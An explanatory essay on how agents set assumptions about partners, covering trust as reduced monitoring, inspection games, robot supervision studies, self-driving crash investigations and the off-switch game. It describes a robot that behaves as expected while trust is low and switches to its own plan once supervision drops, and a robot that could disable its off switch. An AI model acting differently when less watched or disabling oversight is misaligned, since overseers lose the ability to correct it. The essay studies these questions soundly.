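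The same reasoning applies to an agent negotiating with a hotel's booking assistant. If the agent has learned that the assistant usually offers a discount on the second request, it can, for example, ask twice but keep a refundable room elsewhere so that the trip doesn't depend on the discount.

### Estimating hostility, and sellers who wait

All these methods require the designer to choose a number (the size of a set, a budget, β or p). Past behavior is the natural basis for that choice.

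The size of a set is the easiest to estimate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to calculate a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. If a hotel got 9 of 10 bookings right, a standard 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. With 90 of 100 right, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%, so the agent can become less cautious as it collects data. But the interval covers only the error from a small sample, and it assumes that the hotel behaves the same way each time.

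To set a budget, the designer can count how many things went wrong on each past trip. If fewer than one trip in 100 had more than three price rises, a budget of three may be enough. Counting failures per trip also picks up failures that tend to happen together, which a separate estimate for each booking would miss.

To estimate β, Ortega and Legg suggest starting with a range of possible values and updating their probabilities after each round. The agent can then draw one value at random according to those probabilities, play the best response to it, and repeat. The agent can also test whether the counterpart is reacting to the agent's private strategy at all. With the two-armed bandit, it could play predictably for a while and see whether its winnings change. The hostile machine with β = −1 would give a predictable player about 5.5 rewards in 20 rounds instead of 10, which is usually enough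 to notice. The agent would earn about 4.5 fewer rewards during this test than by flipping a coin, and that loss is a form of checking cost.

Estimating p was harder than the first poker results suggested. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses could fit the model too closely and do worse against the real opponent. When they built the model from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the strategy both easier to beat and less profitable. Even a million games of the opponent playing itself were no use, because it never entered many of the situations that a different player would lead it into. They got better models by watching it play a program that never folded and called or raised at random, which forced it to show how it behaved in those situations. Their new method lets the agent trust the model more in situations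 it has observed more often.

A booking agent that has only placed small orders has the same problem. It may learn nothing from a hundred $20 purchases about what a seller would do with $2,000.

A patient foe can exploit this gap by behaving well until the agent trusts it. Ortega and Legg note that their model describes a single round, and that learning from past rounds requires further assumptions, such as the environment's behavior staying the same over time. The foe's behavior does change, but only after the agent has finished measuring it. Until then, the agent will estimate β to be zero or even positive, and more small orders will only make it more confident in that estimate.

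A perfect record can be a slightly bad sign. Suppose 1% of sellers are dishonest and fill every small order flawlessly so that they can cheat on a large one later, while the rest are honest but get one order in 100 wrong. An honest seller has only about a 37% chance of filling 100 orders without a mistake. After 100 flawless orders, the chance that the seller is dishonest has therefore risen from 1% to about 2.7%. That is still low, but being cheated on a $2,000 order could cost the agent as much as it has spent on all the small orders combined.

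For an order that size, the agent should decide how hostile to assume the seller is based on what the seller could gain by cheating and how much of the loss the agent could recover. It might pay through a service that holds the money until the goods arrive. As long as the service is honest, this protects the agent without an estimate of β.

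## Reducing checks as a partner's record grows

An agent that orders from the same seller every week learns more about the seller with each order. If it keeps checking every delivery, it wastes most of the money it spends on checks, but if it stops checking, the seller may notice and start to cheat. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies this trade-off by treating trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that the more an agent trusts a partner, the less often it checks what the partner did.

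*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using this definition. The definition separates trust from cooperation, since a buyer can pay every bill on time and still inspect every delivery. It also lets anyone measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what a person believes or how an AI model works inside.

There is some evidence that people check a partner less as the partner's record grows. Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a repeated game in which one player could entrust money to another. Players who had to pay to learn what their partner had done checked much less often than players who could see everything, and mostly in the early rounds, but they trusted their partners no less.

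### Tit-for-tat when information costs money

Han and colleagues used a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one of their examples, a customer uses an online shop's automated sales assistant. The assistant cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing something more expensive. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the assistant and defects by calling the shop's human staff instead.

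If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, though, two players who keep cooperating earn more than two who keep defecting.

*Tit-for-tat*, the best-known strategy for this game, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. In most models, a player can see the partner's move without effort, but a customer may need to compare several products to find out whether the recommendation was honest. Han and colleagues therefore subtract a checking cost, ε, from a tit-for-tat player's payoff in every round.

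Their alternative, trust-based cooperation, starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, the player cooperates in each round and checks the partner's move only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The model also includes an exploiter, who cooperates until the threshold is reached and then defects in every round.

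The table gives the average earnings per round in a 50-round game with ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and p = 0.25, calculated from Perret and colleagues' formulas.

| Player | Partner uses the same strategy | Partner is an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Trusting | 0.93 | −0.25 |

Two players of the same kind always cooperate, so the values in the first column differ only because of checks. The tit-for-tat player makes 50 checks, which use up 12.5 units in total. The trusting player makes three and then about 12 more, which use up less than 4 units in total.

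Against the exploiter, the tit-for-tat player earns 3 units over the first three rounds, loses 1 in the fourth and then defects too. Its 50 checks bring its total to a loss of 10.5 units. The trusting player takes four rounds on average to catch the exploiter, so it loses 4 units instead of 1. It saves 1 unit by skipping some checks and ends with a loss of 12.5 units.

Both losses come mostly from checking a partner who has already cheated. If the trusting player could leave at that point, as a real customer could, it would lose only about 2 units over the whole game.

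Trusting therefore earns 2 units less than tit-for-tat against an exploiter, but almost 9 more with a trusting partner. If every partner is one or the other, trusting is the better strategy unless more than about 80% are exploiters. Exploiting a trusting player earns only about 10 units here, while trusting them in return would earn 46.

### Where trust helps and where it doesn't

Both papers model a population of 100 players to see which strategies would spread. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new. Some always cooperate and some always defect. The researchers calculate how much of the time the population spends using each strategy.

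In the prisoner's dilemma, Han and colleagues found that the trusting strategy was the most common when a check cost up to about 0.3. At higher costs, players who always defect took over, but cooperation was still more common than in a population without the trust-based strategies.

Perret and colleagues extended the model to milder games. In a *snowdrift* game, a player who cooperates alone still does better than if both players defect. In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so a player only needs to be sure that the partner will. In the model, trust raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high. It added little in stag hunts, even though trusting players were common there. Once cooperation was established, players who always cooperated did just as well without checking their partners.

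This changed when players could defect by mistake. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one slip sets off repeated retaliation. A trusting player misses any slip that happens in a round it doesn't check. If an honest partner slips in 2% of rounds, a trusting player has about a 21% chance of catching at least one slip in the last 47 rounds, compared with 61% for a player who checks every round. When slips were possible, trust also increased cooperation in stag hunts, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when players slipped 2–3% of the time. Trusting players were still fairly common at a slip rate of 5%.

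When Perret and colleagues cut the checking probability p from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation rose in the two milder games but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. The 50-round example shows why. Checking less saves about 2.5 units with a trusting partner, but it lets an exploiter get away with about 21 defections instead of four, so the trusting player loses another 13 units. The exploiter earns about 45 units, almost as much as an honest player. Han and colleagues likewise found that the trusting strategy did best with a moderate p, except when checks were free.

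### How often to check so that cheating doesn't pay

In the 50-round game, exploiting a trusting player beats cooperating only if p is below about 3.5%, because a player caught cheating loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. In a 20-round game, the threshold is about 10%. An agent can therefore check less often when its partner expects a long relationship, but it should be careful with a seller who is about to close down.

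If a seller has little future business to lose, the agent needs another way to deter cheating. Economists and mathematicians study this problem as an *inspection game*. A seller has no reason to cheat an agent that always checks, so the checks are wasted, but will always cheat an agent that never checks. Neither policy is stable, so each side ends up choosing partly at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the lowest checking rate at which cheating is no longer profitable, which is the same G / (d × (G + P)) as for the random spot checks described earlier. If a seller has $50 to gain (G) and $450 to lose if caught (P), and checks detect 90% of cheating (d = 0.9), the agent needs to check one purchase in nine.

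The seller's cheating rate depends on the agent's costs instead. If a check costs $1 and has a 90% chance of preventing a $50 loss, the agent is indifferent about checking when the seller cheats on one purchase in 45, which is also the break-even point under the rule for one-off checks. Raising the seller's penalty to $950 means that the agent needs to check only one purchase in 18, but the seller still cheats on one in 45. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this observation to George Tsebelis, who argued that heavier penalties reduce policing rather than crime. (It doesn't hold in their own version, where the inspector keeps the fine and so has more to gain from checking.)

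The agent can do better by committing in advance to a checking rate slightly higher than the formula requires. If the seller knows that the agent will keep to this rate whatever happens, the seller has no reason to cheat. People find such commitments hard to keep because checks seem pointless when everyone is honest. A designer can write the rate into an agent's code, but the seller also has to believe that the agent will follow it.

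Sometimes the agent can make only a few checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how to spread them over a longer period when the other side can count them. Suppose the agent can check one of ten purchases, a check always detects cheating, and the seller would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. The agent should then check each of the first nine purchases with probability 1/11 and the last with probability 2/11. If the agent commits to this schedule, the seller behaves until the check has happened and is then free to cheat. The agent should therefore hide its checks where it can, for example by comparing prices on another website.

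### Watching a robot

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, applied similar reasoning to a person supervising a robot that has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. The robot's total cost is 17.80 units if it makes two trips and 13.54 if it carries both items on one tray. Some supervisors don't mind the shortcut, but others worry that the coffee will spill on the parcel. If a worried supervisor sees the robot load the tray and stops it, the total cost rises to 26.54.

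The robot saves 4.26 units if it takes the shortcut unwatched and loses 8.74 if a supervisor who objects is watching. That supervisor needs to watch at least

4.26 / (4.26 + 8.74) ≈ 33%

of the time, or just under 20 minutes in every hour. This is the inspection formula with d = 1.

The calculation assumes that the robot expects the supervisor to object. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the supervisor won't mind, its expected loss from being watched falls to 2.24, and the supervisor has to watch about 66% of the time. Telling the robot clearly that the shortcut is forbidden would halve the time the supervisor has to spend watching.

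The supervisor can also read the robot's plan before it sets off. The robot loses less if the supervisor stops it then, so the supervisor has to read about 43% of plans. But reading a plan takes about 1 unit of effort, while watching a whole delivery takes 8, so reading plans takes much less effort overall.

The researchers asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and grading exam papers for pay. On the first of five tries, 18 watched more than they needed to, five came close to the best split, and nine watched so little that the robot took the shortcut. By the last two tries, most choices were close to the best split. But the robot didn't adapt to the students, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do if it did.

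*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does adapt. While its supervisor's trust is low, the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects. Once trust is high and the supervisor watches less, it switches to a more efficient plan of its own. In an experiment with 79 people, this robot used far fewer resources overall, including the supervisors' time, than one that always did what people expected. It also ended up with more trust than one that always followed its own plan (0.74 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1).

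This was good for the supervisors, because the robot's own plans worked. But the robot followed the same pattern as the exploiter, though without ill will, and a supervisor who relied on the early rounds would have been wrong about how it behaved later. An agent should therefore include some checks that its partner can't predict.

### Thresholds and second chances

Han, Perret and their colleagues fixed p and the trust threshold θ in advance, and assumed that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner starts to trust it. They call this the worst case for a trusting player, who could make exploitation harder by keeping the threshold secret. Raising the threshold also limits the damage from exploitation. In the 50-round example, raising θ from 3 to 10 reduces a trusting player's loss to an exploiter from 12.5 units to 5.5, and lowers its payoff with a trustworthy partner by only about 1.3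 units.

Neither model allows trust to recover, so an honest partner can permanently lose it through one mistake. Perret and colleagues note that second chances could increase cooperation but also exploitation, though they think a cheat might have to cooperate for too long between betrayals to benefit.

However, the exploiter in the example can still gain by cheating. Four rounds of undetected cheating earn it 4 units more than cooperating would. If it realizes at once that it has been caught, it can accept one round of retaliation, in which it loses 2 units, and then cooperate until it is trusted again, for a net gain of 2 units per cycle. A longer probation makes the cycle less frequent, but the exploiter still gains because it earns the normal reward while on probation. Instead of retaliating, the agent could refuse to deal with a cheat for at least four rounds before giving it another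 chance. The cheat would then lose the 1 unit per round it would have earned by cooperating, which is enough to cancel its gain.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers and allows trust to recover. Making a product safe cost a developer 0.5 units, while the fine for an unsafe one was only 0.1 in the main runs, so the fine alone could not deter unsafe products. When checks cost little, developers soon made only safe products. When a check cost 0.5, users checked less, developers began making unsafe products, users became careful again, and the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, users largely stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users then abandoned the technology.

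In another version of the model, where users and developers learned by trial and error, a minority of users who still checked occasionally could keep most developers honest. An agent that rarely checks a popular service may therefore be relying on other customers to check it. However, each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe, so the model leaves out developers who behave well until they are trusted and then cheat.

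### Why small orders say little about large ones

In all these models, the stakes stay the same from round to round, though Han and colleagues varied them between games. When they multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 in games of about 20 rounds, exploiters dominated and trusting players almost disappeared. Trusting players did well at high stakes only when games were long enough to make up for the early betrayals.

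A seller can do more damage if the stakes rise after it has earned the agent's trust. The table applies the inspection formula to a seller that would lose $450 if caught, assuming checks detect 90% of cheating.

| Seller's gain from cheating on an order | Share of such orders to check |
|---|---|
| $5 | 1.2% |
| $50 | 11% |
| $450 | 56% |
| $2,000 | 91% |
| $5,000 | Even checking every order is not enough |

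A long record of small orders is weak evidence of how a seller will handle a large one. A seller who was honest only because there was too little to gain by cheating would have the same record, but may cheat when there is $2,000 to gain.

The required rate stays constant if the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, as it does in von Stengel's model. A deposit that increases with the size of the order would have this effect, but a bad review wouldn't, because it harms the seller about as much after a $5 order as after a $2,000 one.

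Checks in the repeated game also show only what the partner has already done, so they come too late to prevent a loss. Suppose the fourth order in the 50-round game is 100 times larger than the others and the seller cheats on it. The tit-for-tat player and the trusting player both lose 100 units, twice what a player could earn by cooperating in all 50 rounds at normal stakes. When an order is much larger than any before it, the agent should treat the seller as new and check before it pays.

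## Setting assumptions about other road users

Drivers meet most other road users only once, for a few seconds, so they can't build a record of each one's behavior as an agent can with a regular supplier. They have to rely on default assumptions, which engineers and lawmakers have written down more exactly for traffic than for almost anything else.

### The robot that stops in a crowd

A robot that expects too little of people may stop moving. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. A typical planner predicts where each person nearby will walk, adds a margin for error that grows the further ahead it looks, and searches for a path that avoids all the resulting areas. In a dense crowd, these areas can cover the whole floor, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours even though a person could walk through.

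Accurate predictions of people's paths aren't enough if a planner ignores how people will react to the robot. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. A planner that knows their exact paths still finds no gap, because they make room only when they see the robot.

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. Their model starts with a separate prediction for each walker. It then takes each possible combination of paths and multiplies its probability by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

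1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

The distance between the two walkers is d, h controls how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, a combination of paths that puts both walkers in the same spot at the same time loses 99% of its probability, while one that keeps them well apart loses almost none. In the most probable combination, people usually give way to each other. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination and then recalculates.

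Trautman first tested this on overhead video of pedestrians in Zurich. In each run, a simulated robot had the same start and destination as a person who had walked through the crowd. Over ten runs, the robot's paths were about 2% shorter than the pedestrians'. A planner that expected no cooperation took paths about 9% longer than the cooperative planner's. But the people in the video had made room for a real pedestrian and could not react to a simulated robot.

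For *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore sent a real robot through lunchtime crowds in a university cafeteria. They gave it a roughly human-sized torso and a sun hat because people had overlooked a smaller version. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision. The table shows how often the operator stopped it.

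| What the planner expected | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner in the second row was much safer than the one in the first row, even though it had a cruder model of where each person was going. The uncooperative planner found so few clear paths that it tended to creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough.

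A fourth planner moved forward only when the move was sure to be safe. It never had an unsafe run, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square meter. The cooperative planners also became unreliable above 0.8, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder. People may have been more careful than usual because the operator stayed within a few meters of the robot and signs at the doors announced it.

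Expecting people to make room can also make them more likely to do so. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people find a stopped robot hard to understand, because it might be waiting for them or switched off. A robot that keeps looking for a way through shows them that it is trying to get past.

The software in the Google car that hit a bus in 2016 also assumed that someone would make room. The cafeteria robot could make such a mistake safely because it could stop from full speed in half a second. A car on a highway can't stop that quickly, so its designers need to know exactly what it assumes other drivers will do.

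### A safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out assumptions about other road users in a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They point out that no car can guarantee its own safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot escape if the cars around it swerve into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. RSS therefore uses worst-case planning, but limits the worst case to what other drivers might reasonably do.

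The model also rules out too much caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a self-driving car would block traffic in most societies if it changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust.

The simplest case is one car following another. The model assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than b_max. The car behind takes a time ρ to react, and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. If the car behind is travelling at v_r, it covers

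v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ²

while it reacts. By then its speed is v_r + a × ρ, so it needs a further (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) to stop. The car in front, travelling at v_f, also moves forward by v_f² / (2 × b_max) before it stops, which gives the car behind that much more room. The minimum safe distance is therefore

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

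Suppose ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), the safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 meters. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), it is 15 + 0.25 + 120.13 − 56.25, or about 79.1 meters. Doubling the speed roughly triples the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

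The next table shows how the distance changes with the assumption about the car in front.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Safe distance at 15 m/s | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 60.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 90.4 m |
| No limit | 39.8 m | 135.4 m |

If drivers assume no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, they have to treat it as if it were already standing still. A road could then carry much less traffic. With 5-meter cars traveling at 30 meters per second, a lane can carry about 1,280 cars an hour when drivers assume a braking limit of 8 m/s², but only about 770 when they assume no limit.

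Assuming a limit of 8 m/s² is risky because some cars can brake at nearly 10 m/s² on a good surface. If the car in front does so from 30 meters per second, it stops about 11 meters shorter than the model assumes. The model then no longer guarantees safety, but the car behind could still avoid a collision by braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, so one cautious assumption can compensate for an error in another.

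The guarantee holds because two cars can't collide unless the distance between them first becomes unsafe, and the car behind must then respond. Once its reaction time is over, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that this braking is enough to prevent a collision. When several cars are nearby, a car can calculate the limit for each one and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 study, used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to confirm that the rule for following another car prevents collisions.

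Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because road tests alone would take too long. They calculate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours. It would also have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

If each company chose its own value for b_max, it could make its cars faster and smoother by assuming that other drivers never brake very hard, though other people would share the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values.

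IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider when they build a safety model for an automated vehicle. These assumptions concern the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users in common driving scenarios, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), they describe how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles may move, and they should make a vehicle safer without restricting it unnecessarily.

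Developers still have to choose suitable values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, recommends ways to choose them for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and test whether they were reasonable. IEEE's working group warns that following these recommendations does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

The 2022 standard is still active, and IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. The amendment project aimed to cover more scenarios and more kinds of road user.

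### Whom a driver may trust

For decades, Austrian law has allowed human drivers and other road users to assume by default that others will obey the traffic rules. Lawyers call this the *trust principle*. Section 3 of the road traffic act, JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960*, contains the principle and also requires constant care. Drivers can't rely on it around children, blind or partially sighted people with a white cane or yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose behavior clearly shows that they can't recognize the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Drivers must take extra care around them, especially by slowing down.

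Austria's Supreme Court held in OGH (1962) that only people who have taken proper care themselves may rely on the principle, so a speeding driver can't complain that someone else broke the rules. OGH (1994) describes the principle as a limit on how much care the law demands. Without that limit, a driver would be at fault for failing to foresee almost any violation.

The court has also decided what drivers must do when they can't trust someone. They must slow almost to walking pace and be ready to brake when passing children who are walking at the edge of the road, and OGH (1970) considered 40 km/h too fast. Where children are getting off a school bus, OGH (1982) requires drivers to slow down and sound the horn. Under OGH (1974), the exception applies only where the circumstances suggest that children may use the road, so drivers don't have to assume that there is a child behind every parked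 car.

German law has the same principle, but it comes mainly from court decisions. Germany's road traffic regulations do spell out exceptions, requiring drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, people who need help and elderly people. These exceptions cover even an elderly person who looks fit and alert, while the Austrian ones, which depend more on what a driver can see, apparently do not.

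Software can follow a rule of this kind only if it recognizes who the exceptions are. RSS needs less information because its formula uses only positions, speeds and limits on braking and acceleration. But it can't make a car slow down for a child who is still standing on the sidewalk unless someone adds an assumption about what children may do next. Both approaches also depend on the car's sensors and on how its software interprets their data.

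### The pedestrian the software never recognized

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the assumptions built into the car's software.

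The software assigned most types of object a typical goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an object it couldn't identify would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it kept identifying someone as a pedestrian, it could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but it never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

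| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and nowhere in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
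| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using its earlier record of where she had been and fell back on default assumptions, even though it had been tracking her for several seconds. A program that extended her recent movement in a straight line, without classifying her, would probably have predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

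The crossing was illegal, and under a rule like Austria's, a driver may expect an adult on the sidewalk not to step out. But that expectation no longer applies once the person is in the road.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 meters away and could have stopped in about 29 meters at the hardest braking Uber allowed. At 1.2 seconds, when the software detected the emergency, the car needed about 27 meters to stop and had about 22. Even then, the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds.

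The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement.

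Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes. The company said the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

### When a person stops fitting the model

The repeated changes of classification were a sign that none of the software's models fitted Herzberg well. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for a robot to use this kind of sign. The robot predicts that people will usually head for their goal efficiently, but it also tracks how well that prediction matches what they do. When someone does something unlikely under its model, the robot widens the area where it predicts they might go and stays further away.

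The model gives each possible step a score u for how well it serves the person's goal. The probability of a step is proportional to

exp(κ × u)

where κ represents the robot's confidence in its model. If κ is high, the robot expects people to take the best step almost every time. If κ is close to zero, it treats all steps as about equally likely. The formula has the same shape as Ortega and Legg's for friendly and hostile environments, but here the number describes how well the model fits and has nothing to do with the person's intentions.

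Suppose a pedestrian can walk straight ahead, with a score of 0, or step to the left or right, each with a score of −1. The robot assigns a 90% probability to κ being 4 and a 10% probability to it being 0.5, so it predicts a 91% chance, approximately, that the pedestrian will continue straight ahead. If the pedestrian steps left, the probability that κ is 0.5 rises from 10% to about 63%, and after a second step to the left it reaches about 96%. The robot then predicts only a 47% chance that the next step will be straight ahead.

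The robot doesn't need the reason for the pedestrian's turn, which might be a puddle that its sensors can't detect. If the pedestrian walks straight ahead again, the robot's confidence recovers and its predictions narrow.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a person. They combined the predictions with a limit on how far the drone might stray from its planned path to calculate a bound on the risk of collision. The calculation has to keep up with the person, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialized hardware to speed it up.

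Wider predictions can make a robot freeze again if several people behave unexpectedly at once. But this method makes the robot cautious only around people who don't fit its model, so it can still expect everyone else to behave normally.

### Robotaxis on public roads

An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 because it relied too confidently on a prediction of what the car would do. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. Nobody was hurt.

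Zoox recalled the software in all 270 of its affected vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that at speeds over 40 mph its vehicles could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about another vehicle that approached slowly from the side and then stopped (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025). According to the report, Zoox had updated all its driverless vehicles on public roads by 17 April.

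The Google car had made the opposite mistake when it predicted that the bus would yield, so a more pessimistic default would not have prevented both crashes. A robotaxi that planned for both possibilities could have slowed down until it was clear what the other driver was doing.

Other people also have to make assumptions about robotaxis, and police officers and road workers have not always been able to count on them to follow the rules. In November 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, issued two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The recalls came days after California barred the company's cars from freeways, according to Sinkewicz (2026),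 in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

Earlier that month, the regulator had begun examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past school buses with their stop signs out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the update. Waymo had reported no collisions, but children getting off a bus may step into the road because they expect traffic to stop.

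## Setting assumptions about people who instruct or bargain with an agent

A person who gives an agent instructions or bargains with it over a price can explain what they want and answer questions, which a pedestrian in the road usually can't do. How far the agent should rely on the answers depends on two assumptions. One is that the person is competent, meaning that they know the relevant facts and choose what serves their own goals. The other is that they mean well and aren't trying to gain at the expense of the agent's owner. Either assumption can fail on its own. The traveler who types the wrong month for the trip to Vienna means well but has made a mistake. A hotel manager who falsely claims that two other guests want the last room may be competent but is trying to gain at the owner's expense.

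The agent needs different precautions in the two cases. Reading the dates back to the traveler will usually reveal a typing error, but if the agent asks the manager to confirm the claim, the manager will only repeat it. To guard against a false claim, the agent needs evidence from someone else, or a deal that works whether or not the claim is true, such as a refundable room in another hotel.

### People who usually choose well

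The standard way to describe imperfect competence is the *noisy-rational* model. It assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes get it wrong, and that they make fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply it to a person who can either let a robot do something or stop it. Let U be what the action is worth to the person, with stopping worth 0. The probability that the person allows the action is

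1 / (1 + exp(−U / τ))

where τ describes how error-prone the person is. If τ is close to zero, the person almost always decides correctly, and if it is very large, they might as well flip a coin. With two options, this is the same formula that Fisac and colleagues used for pedestrians, with τ equal to 1/κ.

If τ is 5, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time, an action worth −5 about 27% of the time, and an action worth −50 only about once in 22,000 times. The model is too optimistic about some kinds of error, because people are probably about as likely to type the wrong month when booking a $2,000 trip as when booking a $50 one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the model for its simplicity and note that real human decisions are much harder to describe.

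### The off-switch game

Their paper is about when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and leave the person no chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also propose an action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

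Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −5. Acting alone earns an average of 2.5, and switching itself off earns 0. If the robot asks a person who always decides correctly, the average is 5, because the action goes ahead only when it is worth 10. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whichever way the truth lies, the average is

½ × 10 × (1 − e) − ½ × 5 × e = 5 − 7.5e

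Asking is therefore better than acting alone when e is below one third. The earlier rule for checks that raise false alarms gives the same threshold, since the person catches 1 − e of the bad actions and wrongly stops e of the good ones. If the question also takes 1 unit of the person's time, asking is better only when e is below one fifth.

The next table repeats the calculation for a noisy-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes about the action worth 10 than about the one worth −5.

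| τ | Stops the good action | Allows the bad action | Average result of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never | 0.7% | 4.98 |
| 5 | 12% | 27% | 3.73 |
| 12 | 30% | 40% | 2.49 |
| 50 | 45% | 48% | 1.56 |

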